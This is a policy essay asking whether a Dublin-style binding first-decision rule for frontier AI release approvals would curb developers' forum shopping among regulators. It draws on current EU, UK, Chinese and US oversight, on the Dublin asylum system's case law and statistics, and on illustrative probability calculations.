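# Binding first decisions on frontier AI releases: would a Dublin-style rule stop developers shopping for lenient regulators?

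## The rule, and who can stop the release of an AI model today

A first-decision rule is an agreement among several jurisdictions that the first regulator to approve or refuse a case decides it for all of them. It is usually compared to the European Union's Dublin Regulation, which assigns each asylum claim to a single member state. For AI, the rule would cover decisions on whether a developer may release a new model. It would be meant to stop developers from taking their models to the most lenient regulator.

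Suppose a company has finished a model and wants to sell it in three countries. The first has a strict regulator, which spends four months on its own tests and rejects a fair number of applicants. The second has a lenient regulator, which reads the company's own safety report and decides in three weeks. The third country's regulator is somewhere in between. If the three work separately, the company will probably apply to the lenient one first, earn some money, and then apply to the strict one once the product has a few million users and has caused no disasters. Or it could apply to the strict regulator early and, if rejected, apply to the other two the next day.

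Now suppose the first decision binds all three countries. The company is shut out everywhere if the strict regulator refuses, but it can release in every market, including the strict country's, if the lenient one approves. It gets only one try, so it needs to choose its regulator carefully.

The model in this example is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. A model that qualifies one year can therefore be ordinary two years later. Governments used a similarly relative definition around the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain. It covered models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

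A release approval is a public authority's decision on whether a developer may make a model available. The term covers both formal legal power and power that exists only in practice, because a government that can get a model switched off controls its release even if no law gives it that power. Forum shopping means choosing where to apply because a favourable decision is more likely, faster or cheaper there. Choosing the quicker of two equally careful regulators does no harm. The harm comes from wrongful approval, where a regulator approves a product it would have refused if fully informed.

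### Allocation, single application, recognition

The rule has three parts, and real regimes often have one or two of them without the rest.

The allocation rule determines which authority decides a case. It uses an entry point, the fact that ties the case to its first authority. This may be the border a person crossed, the city where a company has its head office, or the place where the company chose to file. An authority that handles a case on behalf of several jurisdictions is their lead authority. An allocation rule can work without making the first decision binding. For example, a group of countries could agree that a developer's home regulator always examines a model first, and each country could still make its own decision afterwards.

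The single-application rule bars an applicant from trying again before another authority. It too could exist by itself. Countries might agree that a developer refused by one of them must wait a year before applying to another, without agreeing on where developers apply first or what effect an approval has abroad. The rule is harder to draft than it looks, because it must settle whether a company that expects a refusal and withdraws its application the day before has used up its try. If only a decision counts, a well-advised company will withdraw often. Somebody must also judge whether a model that the company has retrained a little and renamed is the same case.

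Recognition is the effect that one authority's approval or refusal has in other jurisdictions. For example, a small country with no testing staff could pass a law accepting whatever its larger neighbour approves. It would need nobody else's consent, and developers could still apply wherever they liked. Countries can limit recognition with an objection right, which lets other authorities contest a lead authority's decision or suspend its effect in their own territory.

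Approvals and refusals need separate treatment here, because a country can recognise one and ignore the other.

| What the other countries must accept | After a first yes | After a first no |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The company still needs each of the other approvals | The company can try elsewhere |
| Approvals only | Every market opens | The company can try elsewhere |
| Refusals only | The company still needs each of the other approvals | Every market closes |
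| Approvals and refusals (the first-decision rule) | Every market opens | Every market closes |

The main worry is a system that recognises only approvals, because a developer can keep applying until one regulator approves, and that decision then binds all those that refused. For a patient developer, such a system is about as strict as its most lenient regulator. A system that recognises only refusals has the opposite fault. Any one regulator, perhaps one protecting a domestic developer, can keep a foreign model out of countries that would have approved it.

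### Does it end the shopping or raise the prize?

Some people see the rule as an obvious fix because it stops a company from trying again elsewhere after a refusal. When the company can go to another regulator, it loses only a few months and one market. The strict regulator may then wonder what its strictness achieves, particularly if its own citizens can reach the model over the internet anyway. A refusal that was final everywhere would constrain the company more.

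Others think the rule favors the lenient regulator. In the example above, that regulator's approval used to open one market and now opens three, so a company will do more to get it, such as opening a subsidiary there, hiring former officials, or timing its application well. A lenient country that wants the jobs and prestige of being where AI companies apply first also has more to offer them. Any wrongful approval it issues now applies in every country bound by the rule.

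These views are compatible. The rule would stop developers from trying a second regulator, but it would also make the choice of the first one more valuable. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how the first regulator is assigned. Developers would have little room to shop if the assignment depended on something they could not easily move. If they could choose where to file, they could still pick the most lenient regulator, and would gain more by doing so.

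### Who can stop a release in December 2026

All of this assumes that regulators approve or reject a model before its release. Among the EU, Britain, China and the United States, only China has a formal step for doing so.

The EU has broad legal powers over AI models, but developers do not need its approval before releasing one. Its AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, and Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce them, which it does through its AI Office. For these duties, one authority therefore acts for all 27 member states, and a developer cannot choose among national regulators. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, counts this as an advantage over EU data protection law, which is enforced through 27 national systems.

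The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if those do not suffice, evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if needed. As a last step, under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3 percent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Christoph also describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation to expand it to at least 160 staff by 2030.

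None of these steps requires a developer to wait for permission. According to guidance from the European Commission, a provider must tell the Commission once it knows that a model it is building will rank among the most advanced, and must assess and reduce the model's serious risks. The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses with the company how it is meeting these duties, and to use its formal powers only if those talks fail. A company can therefore release a model before hearing from the Office, and may never hear from it.

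That is awkward for a first-decision rule, because when a regulator stays silent, other countries have no decision to recognise. The closest the EU comes to approving a model is under Article 93. If a provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The declaration settles a particular concern about the model but does not approve the model itself.

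Britain tests AI models extensively but has no power to stop their release. Its AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, examines models before and after release. Sandle reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others give it early access under voluntary agreements. It had tested over 30 models by October 2025, according to a ministerial answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute depends on companies' goodwill and cannot compel them to share anything. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. It added that voluntary cooperation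 does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

The government had seemed open to changing this. In July a minister told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of its approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, called for independent testing before commercial release and compared it with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test, arguing that no country could pass such a law alone and that one that tried might lose access to the newest models. Officials also fear that a new regulator could lead the institute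 to lose its early access to American tools, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026).

Reynolds describes developers skipping the strict country altogether, which is worse than forum shopping. The European experience suggests this is somewhat less likely. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI all signed the code of practice that goes with the AI Act, knowing that enforcement powers were on the way. But the EU is a much bigger market than Britain, and it doesn't require developers to wait for approval. A first-decision rule would partly help with Reynolds's problem, because a large group of countries would be harder for a developer to avoid than Britain alone. Within the group, though, developers could still all choose not to file first in a strict Britain.

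In China, a developer must deal with the regulator before the public can use a model. The government's 2023 rules, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, apply to generative AI services for the public in mainland China. Article 17 of the text in the legal database CYRILLA requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. According to Qian's *China's AI Landscape*, every public-facing model has in practice had to go through filing before launch since 2023.

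Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, says that filing in China turned into approval over time, as regulators began to hold back registration until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its fit with "core socialist values". Loesel was arguing against pre-release review in the United States and had reason to portray the Chinese system harshly, but filing does work like a licence, because it must precede launch and an official can decline to complete it. Regulators have still let many services through. The official count was 796 on 28 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*, and 988 on 30 June, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*. These counts cover completed filings, so they give little indication of how often regulators refuse.

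China has a modest form of recognition within its own borders. A company that builds an application on someone else's already filed model registers the application instead of filing again. Digital Policy Alert notes that local offices handle this registration when the application reaches the model through a programming interface. Most other governments do not assess a model's ideological fit, so they would have little reason to accept China's judgement of it as their own.

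Chinese developers may also have to go through an authority before exporting a model. In October 2026 the government proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models, to its list of export-controlled technologies, and companies must register before they export anything on that list. An account affiliated with the state broadcaster said two leading developers had already completed registration, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

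Review of AI models before release is formally voluntary in the United States, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Yet in June 2026 the government caused two of the country's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Its decision took effect everywhere without a treaty or recognition by any other government.

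No jurisdiction has adopted a first-decision rule for frontier models, and most lawmaking places duties on developers instead. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine frameworks for governing these models, including American state bills, the EU's code of practice and a set of international company commitments. Their shared core requires developers to write and publish a safety framework, and to assess and reduce their risks. A company can do all of this without an official ever ruling on a release. The most forceful provision in the set, a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, appeared in a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains it.

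Some international work points towards shared judgements. Christoph describes a network that includes the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea and is developing common methods for evaluating models. Britain wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek agreement on technical standards and independent verification, while keeping the option of acting at home before the talks finish. Common methods would make it easier for one regulator to trust another's results. But most of these governments would still not formally approve or refuse releases, and a first-decision rule would have to introduce such decisions before it could bind anyone to them.

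## What the Dublin system does, and whether it stopped asylum shopping

The Dublin system of asylum rules is named after the city where European governments signed the first version, a convention, in 1990. EU regulations followed in 2003 and 2013, and a new regulation took over on 12 June 2026. Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and Liechtenstein take part by treaty.

Governments wanted the rules to solve two problems. Some people applied in several countries, or crossed several to apply in the one they preferred, which critics call asylum shopping. Others could not get their claims heard anywhere, because each country sent them on to the next. To solve both problems, governments agreed that exactly one country should examine each claim.

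Dublin is a rule for allocating asylum applications among countries, with a single-application rule attached. Many summaries describe it as a first-decision rule, which is mostly wrong. Separate EU laws determine what effect a decision has in other countries, and the EU's top court confirmed in 2024 that one country's grant of asylum does not bind the others.

### How the system picks a country

The rules in force until June 2026 were in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 604/2013* (2013), usually known as Dublin III. Officials in the country where a person applied went down a ranked list of criteria and stopped at the first one that fitted:

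1. An unaccompanied child's claim went to the country where a parent, sibling or other close relative was legally present, if that served the child's interests. A child without relatives in Europe stayed with the country where the child had applied.
2. If a family member already had protection in a country, or was waiting there for a first decision, that country also took the new claim, provided the people concerned asked for this in writing.
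3. A country that had given the applicant a visa or residence permit was responsible. This held for up to six months after a visa expired and two years after a permit did.
4. If the applicant had crossed an outer border irregularly, the country on the other side of that border was responsible for 12 months. After that, the claim could fall to a country where the person had lived for at least five months.
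5. Separate rules covered people who entered without needing a visa and people who applied in an airport's transit area.

If nothing on the list fitted, the first country where the person had applied was responsible.

Irregular entry is the best-known criterion, but it ranks fairly low on the list. Until 2026 the Dublin rules placed obligations only on governments. Contrary to a common belief, they did not require asylum seekers to apply in the first EU country they reached (Peers 2024, *The new EU asylum laws, part 6*). An asylum seeker could lawfully apply in Germany after walking through Greece and Austria, and it was then up to Germany to find out which country was responsible and send the person there.

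To find out, officials relied heavily on Eurodac, an EU-wide database of fingerprints from asylum applicants and people who crossed an outer border irregularly. A match shows that another country has already registered the person. Without one, officials can still use tickets or the applicant's own account as evidence, but the other country can dispute this more easily. Gaps in the database therefore make responsibility harder to prove. German police caught about 128,000 migrants near the borders in 2023, and only 7.9 percent of them had an earlier registration in another European country. Some applicants have reportedly burned their fingertips to avoid a match. A border country also has a reason to fingerprint people slowly, since each set of prints it records is evidence that it is responsible.

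The country where the applicant is present then sends the other country one of two requests. A take-charge request is for someone who has not applied in the other country but whose case belongs there under the criteria. It must be sent within three months of the application, or within two months of a Eurodac match, and the other country has two months to reply. A take-back request is for someone who has already applied in the other country, which must reply within a month, or within two weeks if there is a Eurodac match. In both procedures, failing to reply in time counts as acceptance, and a country that sends its request too late generally keeps the case.

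Dublin III also covered applicants who withdrew because they expected a refusal. A person who withdrew a claim and filed another elsewhere went back to the first country, which had to let the person finish the old claim or file a new one there.

The transfer had to take place within six months of the other country's acceptance, or of the final decision on an appeal that had suspended the transfer. The limit rose to a year if the person was in prison and to 18 months if they absconded. If the deadline passed, responsibility moved to the country that had asked for the transfer.

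Without this deadline, an applicant who was never transferred could wait for years without any country examining the claim. But the deadline also means that an applicant who stays put for long enough has it examined by a different country, which the rest of the system is designed to prevent.

One example comes from *N. A. K. and Others v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2024), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU on two German cases. A Lebanese man, M.E.O., applied for asylum in Poland and then in Germany in March 2020. Poland agreed in April to take him back, and in July a German court declined to stop the removal. But the authorities failed to carry it out before the six-month transfer deadline passed on 31 January 2021, so Germany became responsible for his claim.

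Finally, the discretionary clause in Article 17 allowed any government to examine a claim lodged with it even though another country was responsible. Germany used the clause for Syrians in August 2015, when Hungary had announced that it would stop taking people back. Applicants cannot insist that a government use it. In a 2024 case, a Somali man whom Sweden had refused asked Ireland to use the clause for him, and the Court ruled that EU law did not entitle him to an effective remedy against Ireland's refusal, according to *Jurisprudence related to asylum pronounced by the Court of Justice* (2025), a digest by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA).

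### What a yes or a no is worth in the next country

The leading case on grants, known as QY, concerned a Syrian woman who had refugee status in Greece and then applied in Germany. Germany could ordinarily have refused to examine her claim because she already had protection, but a German court ruled this out, holding that refugees' living conditions in Greece put her at serious risk of inhuman or degrading treatment. German officials examined her case themselves and gave her subsidiary protection rather than refugee status. She sued for refugee status, and Germany's highest administrative court asked the Court of Justice whether the Greek decision bound Germany.

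EU member states may automatically recognise each other's grants of refugee status, but EU law does not oblige them to, according to *Refugee status* (2024), the CJEU's press release on a case about a refugee recognised in Greece who applied again in Germany. Germany had not chosen automatic recognition, so its officials had to carry out a new and up-to-date examination. They also had to take "full account" of the Greek decision and its grounds, and contact the Greek authority as soon as possible. *Uniformity of refugee status in EU law and secondary movements* (Stoyanova, 2025) concludes that an earlier grant has some significance but is very far from automatically binding.

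A grant of refugee status does bind other member states in one respect, because none of them may extradite the refugee to the country of origin while the grant stands, as Agence Europe's *Granting of refugee status in an EU country precludes extradition* reports. The Court decided this on the same day as the QY ruling, in a case about a Turkish national of Kurdish origin whom Türkiye wanted Germany to extradite on suspicion of homicide. The decision does not oblige Germany to give him refugee status itself.

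Refusals have more effect across borders. The other half of the 2024 judgment concerned a stateless Palestinian mother from Gaza who had applied for asylum in Spain and Belgium before coming to Germany with her two children in November 2019. Belgium had refused her that July, and she had not appealed. Germany asked Spain to take the family back, but Spain declined, and Germany never asked Belgium. In 2021 German officials rejected the new claims without a full examination, saying that Belgium had already refused her and she had offered nothing new.

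The CJEU held that EU law allows this. It reasoned that if only a country's own earlier refusals counted, people with a final refusal might shop around, moving to "a second or even third Member State" in the hope of a better result from a full new examination. The judges also relied on mutual trust, the principle that member states presume each other's asylum decisions to be sound.

The permission applies only if the first refusal is final and comes from a country that uses the same EU definition of who qualifies for protection, a condition that excludes Denmark and Norway. The applicant can also reopen the matter with new evidence, and the Court has held that one of its own judgments can count as something new if it makes success significantly more likely. M.E.O. won because he had applied in Germany several weeks before Poland closed his file, so Germany had no final Polish decision to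 rely on.

Under the 2013 directive that the Court was interpreting, a country could treat another's refusal as decisive but did not have to. Under the procedures regulation that replaced the directive in June 2026, countries must reject repeat claims that contain nothing new.

So the asylum system is closest to the arrangement in which countries accept each other's refusals but not their approvals. An asylum seeker who is quickly approved by a lenient country gains the right to live only in that country. Many would rather live elsewhere, so much of asylum shopping is about where to live, and the choice of examiner follows from that.

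### Where trust between countries runs out

Sending asylum seekers back to the responsible country assumes that it will treat them decently. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court in Strasbourg, rejected that assumption for Greece in *M.S.S. v Belgium and Greece* in January 2011. Belgium had sent an Afghan asylum seeker back to Greece under the Dublin rules. The court found that Greece had violated the European Convention on Human Rights by how it detained him and then by leaving him without support. It found that Belgium, despite following the Dublin rules correctly, had also violated the Convention by sending him there when it knew or should have known how he would be treated.

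Norway had already announced in February 2008 that it would stop all transfers to Greece, and Finland announced a similar stop that April. Norway went back to judging each case separately in September. After the ruling in Strasbourg and a similar one by the Court of Justice, EU lawmakers wrote an exception into Dublin III. A country may not transfer anyone to a state where "systemic flaws" in the asylum procedure and reception conditions create a risk of inhuman or degrading treatment. It must check the remaining criteria for another responsible country, and examine the claim itself if it finds none.

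*Tarakhel v Switzerland* (2014) extended the limit to a country whose system had not collapsed. A couple with six children had left a reception centre in Bari, Italy, without permission and applied in Austria and then in Switzerland. The Swiss authorities wanted to return them to Italy, which had received over 14,000 applications in 2013 and had 9,630 reception places. The Strasbourg court held, by 14 votes to 3, that general trust in Italy was not enough for a family with small children, and that Switzerland first had to obtain assurances that Italy would house this family suitably.

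These rulings protect asylum seekers, but they also weaken the allocation rule, because a country with bad enough reception conditions stops receiving transfers. This gives its government less reason to repair the asylum system, though no government is likely to wreck its system just to avoid transfers.

In late 2022, Italy's Dublin office asked other countries to suspend nearly all transfers to Italy. It first gave a technical reason, but the real reason, it later became clear, was that too many people had arrived for the places available. In December 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that a country cannot escape its obligations by announcing a suspension, and that a suspension does not by itself prove systemic flaws. National judges must examine the actual conditions, using reliable and current information. The Court reasoned that ruling otherwise would encourage applicants to travel on to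 countries where they expected better treatment. In April 2025 the EUAA noted that Italy was still suspending most transfers.

Italy lost the legal argument but has given up very little, because if it doesn't take a person back within six months, responsibility passes to the country that asked it to. Germany may therefore have to decide a case even if it correctly argues that the case belongs to Italy.

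### How many people go back

Few people do go back, as the table below shows. The figures for all EU countries in 2019 and for Germany and France in 2024 come from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The overall 2025 figures are provisional, come from the EUAA's *Section 6. Responsibility for an application for international protection*, and cover the EU and the four associated countries. The German figures for 2025 come from osna.fm's *Germany Delivers Only 5% of Requested Asylum Transfers to Other EU Nations*, a news article based on data from the country's migration office. The article's own numbers work out at 15 percent, not the 5 percent in its headline.

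| Countries and year | Requests | People transferred | Transfers per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU countries, 2019 | 142,494 | 23,737 | 17 |
| Germany, 2024 | 74,581 | 5,827 | 8 |
| France, 2024 | 30,986 | 2,624 | 8 |
| Germany, 2025 | 35,942 | 5,377 | 15 |
| EU and associated countries, 2025 | about 120,000 (replies to requests) | about 18,000 | 15 |

The ratios are rough because countries can send more than one request about the same person, and a transfer may happen the year after the request. Germany's ratio appears to improve between 2024 and 2025 because its requests fell by about half, but its transfers also fell slightly.

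Receiving countries accepted 23,912 of Germany's transfer requests in 2025, about two thirds, but Germany transferred fewer than one in four of the people concerned. Some of those acceptances will have been tacit, because failing to reply counts as accepting. Court rulings explain only part of the gap between acceptances and transfers, since national courts mostly upheld transfers in 2025, according to the EUAA. The rest must come from people who disappear, practical failures, and governments that accept a request but then don't take the person. Over about three years to August 2026, Germany asked Italy to take back around 35,000 people, and Italy took 15. Transfers to Italy from all countries fell to a record low in 2025.

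The transfers that do happen largely cancel out. Germany sent 5,827 people to other countries in 2024 and received 4,591. France sent 2,624 and received 2,201. These transfers may well have put each person in the right country under the criteria, which matters a great deal for a child joining a parent. But they do very little to move cases from the countries people prefer to the countries where they arrived. Germany's net reduction was 1,236 people, against almost 75,000 requests.

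The number of people who apply more than once is harder to establish. The nearest substitute is the number of Dublin requests, although it includes people who have never applied anywhere else. Replies to requests fell by 24 percent in 2025, to the lowest level since 2021, and the EUAA takes this as a sign that fewer people moved on to lodge a second application. It adds that asylum applications also fell overall, so the Dublin rules may not have contributed to the drop. In Ireland in 2012, two thirds of the people whose claims had failed were already known to the British border authorities, a third of them under a different nationality. This suggests that many had tried or considered another country first, although people can be known to border officials without having applied for asylum.

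People have good reason to try, because countries reach very different results for applicants of the same nationality. According to European Commission figures for the first nine months of 2015, Italy granted protection to almost every Afghan applicant whose case it decided, while Bulgaria granted it to about 6 percent. Some of this gap may come from differences between the applicants, since Afghans who reach Bulgaria may have different histories from those who reach Italy, but that is unlikely to explain most of it. QY's case avoids this problem, because Greece and Germany assessed the same woman and gave her different statuses.

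An applicant's chance of protection can be under one in ten or close to certain, depending on the country. A single-application rule therefore leaves some people without protection that another country would have given them, which gives them a strong reason to evade the rule. If every country decided alike, being sent to one rather than another would not change an applicant's chances.

### What changed in June 2026

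Dublin III's successor, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1351* (2024), keeps the basic design of one responsible country, chosen by ranked criteria, with requests and transfers between countries. Most of its changes, which Peers describes, are meant to close loopholes in Dublin III.

Asylum seekers themselves now have a duty to apply in the country they first enter, or in the one that gave them a valid visa or permit. The popular account of Dublin includes this duty, but it did not exist for roughly the system's first 35 years. Those who apply elsewhere can lose some of their support, though not a basic standard of living, and officials must make exceptions for likely victims of trafficking.

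A country remains responsible for 20 months after an irregular crossing, up from 12, for three years after a residence permit expires, up from two, and for 18 months after a visa expires, up from six. The rules no longer include the clause that shifted a case to a country where the person had lived for five months.

Waiting out the transfer deadline has become harder for some people. The ordinary limit is still six months, but the limit for people who abscond rises from 18 months to three years. The longer limit now also covers people who physically resist transfer or deliberately make themselves unfit to travel. Under the new rule, M.E.O. would probably have gained nothing by hiding. But he succeeded under the ordinary six-month limit, and people can still do that when the authorities are too slow.

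Appeals against transfers are narrower. Judges may consider only the risk of inhuman treatment, new circumstances since the decision, and the family criteria. Applicants have between one and three weeks to appeal.

Some changes favour applicants. The family criteria now cover families formed on the way to Europe, such as a couple who married in Türkiye after leaving Syria. A new criterion covers people who obtained a diploma in a member state within the previous six years, and irregular entry has moved to the bottom of the list, just above the default. Applicants with a connection to a country are now somewhat more likely to be sent there, which should reduce the number who move on to another country on their own initiative.

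The most ambitious addition is a mechanism for sharing the burden. Each year the EU is to set up a pool of at least 30,000 relocations and €600 million for countries under pressure. Other governments may take people in or pay €20,000 for each person they do not take. People chosen for relocation can mention ties to a particular country but have no right to pick one. This help is meant to give Italy and Greece a reason to accept their role under the criteria. Its success depends on governments that have already objected. Poland's prime minister told the Commission in February 2025 that his country would not implement the package. The new rules have been in force for less than six months.

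### Did it work?

The case for Dublin starts with what would happen without it. Europe has an area without internal border checks, about 30 participating countries and no common asylum authority. Without a rule for assigning claims, a person refused in one country could apply in another, which would have to examine the case from the beginning. Every government could also tell the applicant to apply elsewhere. In 2013 the European Parliament and Council described rapid allocation as a way to guarantee access to a procedure, and this part of the defence is stronger than critics sometimes allow. The default to the first country of application, the rule that a country accepts responsibility if it does not reply to a request, and the transfer deadline all make it more likely that some country will deal with the claim.

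Low transfer numbers also do not rule out deterrence. The statistics do not count people who stayed in Italy or Greece because they expected Germany to send them back, and nobody knows how many there are. However, the chance of a transfer has been small for years, and migrants and smugglers can easily learn this, which may weaken any deterrent effect.

UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, and ECRE, an alliance of European refugee organisations, argue that the system fails to protect asylum seekers fairly, efficiently and effectively. They say it distributes claims unevenly, can seriously delay them, and leaves some unheard. They also object to detaining people awaiting transfer and separating families. Most of these criticisms are hard to dispute for the period around *M.S.S.*, when people returned to Greece by other countries could not rely on getting an asylum procedure at all. The 2013 rules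 and later judgments dealt with some of the problems, mainly by preventing transfers.

Others complained that the system was not strict enough. Kay Hailbronner, a German law professor, told a committee of the German parliament in 2018 that asylum seekers commonly travelled on to the country they preferred and faced practically no sanctions for it. People whom Germany had already removed could arrange to return. Apatzidou, in *Secondary Movements, Subsequent Applications and Inadmissibility*, connects this to the cases of 2024, explaining that the second country looks for ways to reject the repeat claim itself because other countries often refuse to take people back and the deadlines are strict. In effect, some governments have therefore come to rely on each other's refusals of asylum.

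Recognising another country's refusal may be the part of the system that works best, because it requires no transport, escort or cooperation from Italy. The second country reads the first country's file, checks for anything new and, if there is nothing, closes the case. The Court did not settle that this was lawful between EU countries until the end of 2024, and it does not apply to people who leave before the first country has reached a final decision.

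Dublin largely prevented people from getting full examinations in one country after another, and it reduced the number of people for whom no country would take responsibility. It did much less to stop applicants from choosing which country decided their claim. A person who reached Germany without leaving fingerprints elsewhere, or who was still there when the deadline ran out, usually got a German decision. The criteria were fairly hard to manipulate, since few people can change where their relatives live or which border they crossed. The failures came when countries had to apply the criteria, because they had to collect evidence against their own interests and take back people they did not want, and they could often escape both duties by doing nothing for six months.

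## A worked example: how a binding first decision changes the choice of regulator

The Dublin system fell short largely because governments did not carry out the transfers it called for. Suppose instead that under a first-decision rule for AI, every approval or refusal took effect in all participating countries the same day. Developers could still look for the regulator most likely to approve. How much the rule would limit them depends on why regulators disagree, as a small calculation shows.

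Suppose a developer wants to sell a model in three countries, one with a strict regulator, one with a moderate regulator and one with a lenient regulator. All three regulators would refuse the model if they knew everything about it. The strict regulator has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving it, the moderate one 20 percent and the lenient one 40 percent. The developer knows these probabilities, which are invented for this example.

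### If the regulators make unrelated mistakes

We first assume that the regulators' errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one does not change the chance of a mistake by another. This would be roughly true if each ran its own tests and overlooked different things. To keep the arithmetic simple, we use 1,000 unsafe models.

Under the first rule, any approval counts everywhere and developers may try again after a refusal, which is roughly how the EU licenses crypto firms. Developers go to the lenient regulator first, and it approves 400 of the 1,000 unsafe models. The other 600 go to the moderate regulator, which approves a fifth of them, or 120. The remaining 480 go to the strict regulator, which approves 48. In total, 568 unsafe models get through, or 56.8 percent. Multiplying the three chances of refusal (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432) and subtracting the result from one gives the same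 figure.

This is worse than leaving everything to the lenient regulator. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the same problem among people who all mean well. If any one of them can go ahead on their own judgment, the action happens more often than it should. The problem can arise even if all three regulators are honest and careful.

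If the first decision binds but the developer can choose who makes it, all 1,000 models go to the lenient regulator. It approves 400, and the other 600 cannot be submitted to another regulator, so the chance of release is 40 percent. The rule stops 168 unsafe models that a stricter regulator would have approved by mistake after the lenient one had correctly rejected them.

If a lottery picks the regulator instead, each of the three gets about a third of the models. The chance of release is the average of their error rates, 23.3 percent.

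Finally, suppose all three must approve. The lenient regulator passes 400 models, the moderate one passes 80 of those, and the strict one passes 8 of the 80. The chance of release is 0.8 percent.

If regulators' errors are independent, a ban on retries matters more as the number of regulators grows. If ten regulators each wrongly approve 10 percent of unsafe models and developers can retry with all of them, at least one regulator would approve 65 percent of unsafe models. With one binding decision, the figure stays at 10 percent.

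### If they differ only in strictness

Regulators may also disagree because they set different pass marks for the same evidence. Any model that passes a stricter regulator then also passes a more lenient one. With the same error rates as before, the strict regulator approves the 100 unsafe models that look safest out of the 1,000. The moderate one approves those and the next 100, and the lenient one approves those 200 and another 200.

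The other two regulators would now also refuse any model that the lenient one refuses, so the total stays at the lenient regulator's 400 approvals whether or not retries are allowed. If all three must approve, only the strict regulator's 100 pass. The lottery gives the same result as before, because only one regulator reviews each model.

| Rule | Unsafe models released, independent errors | Unsafe models released, strictness only |
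|---|---|---|
| Any approval counts everywhere, retries allowed | 56.8% | 40% |
| First decision binds, developer chooses | 40% | 40% |
| First decision binds, regulator drawn at random | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 10% |

Real regulators would fall between these two cases. If their errors were independent for half the models and they differed only in strictness on the other half, retries would let through 48.4 percent, and a binding first decision would improve on that by 8.4 points. The lottery improves on the developer's choice by 16.7 points in both columns.

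Research on credit ratings suggests what moves regulators from one column to the other. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) studies companies that collect several ratings of a security and publish only the best. In its theory, every agency is honest and its ratings are right on average. When a security is simple, the agencies nearly agree, so the company gains little by shopping. When it is complex, their ratings differ more, and the published ones are too high because the company has chosen the highest. More competition among agencies makes the problem worse. By the same reasoning, a ban on retries would make the most difference for models that are hard to assess, provided the regulators don't all rely on the same tests.

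The table gives the chance that anyone releases the model, but governments may also care how many countries it reaches. With no agreement, each regulator decides only for its own market, and an unsafe model reaches 0.7 markets on average (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4). With a binding first decision and a developer free to choose the regulator, it reaches all three markets 40 percent of the time, or 1.2 markets on average. The lottery brings the average back to 0.7.

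So if a model does harm only where the developer sells it, a first-decision rule that lets developers choose their regulator is worse than no agreement. If a model released in one country can do harm in all of them, the risk depends on whether any regulator approves it. In that case the rule lowers the risk from 56.8 to 40 percent when regulators' errors are independent, but doesn't lower it when regulators differ only in strictness.

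### What caution costs

Requiring all three approvals lets through by far the fewest unsafe models, but it also blocks the most safe ones. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, worked out this trade-off for two reviewers who each accept a given kind of project with probability p. The project goes ahead with probability p(2 − p) if either reviewer can accept it alone, and p² if both must accept it. For a good project that each reviewer would accept nine times in ten, those probabilities are 99 percent and 81 percent. Requiring both reviewers to accept therefore rejects more good projects, though it also lets through fewer bad ones.

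To see the same trade-off with three regulators, suppose that the strict one approves 80 percent of safe models, the moderate one 90 percent and the lenient one 95 percent, and that their errors are again independent. Of every 100 models that developers submit, 95 are safe.

| Rule | Safe models blocked (of 95) | Unsafe models released (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Any approval counts everywhere, retries allowed | 0.1 | 2.8 |
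| First decision binds, developer chooses | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| First decision binds, regulator drawn at random | 11.1 | 1.2 |
| All three must approve | 30.0 | less than 0.1 |

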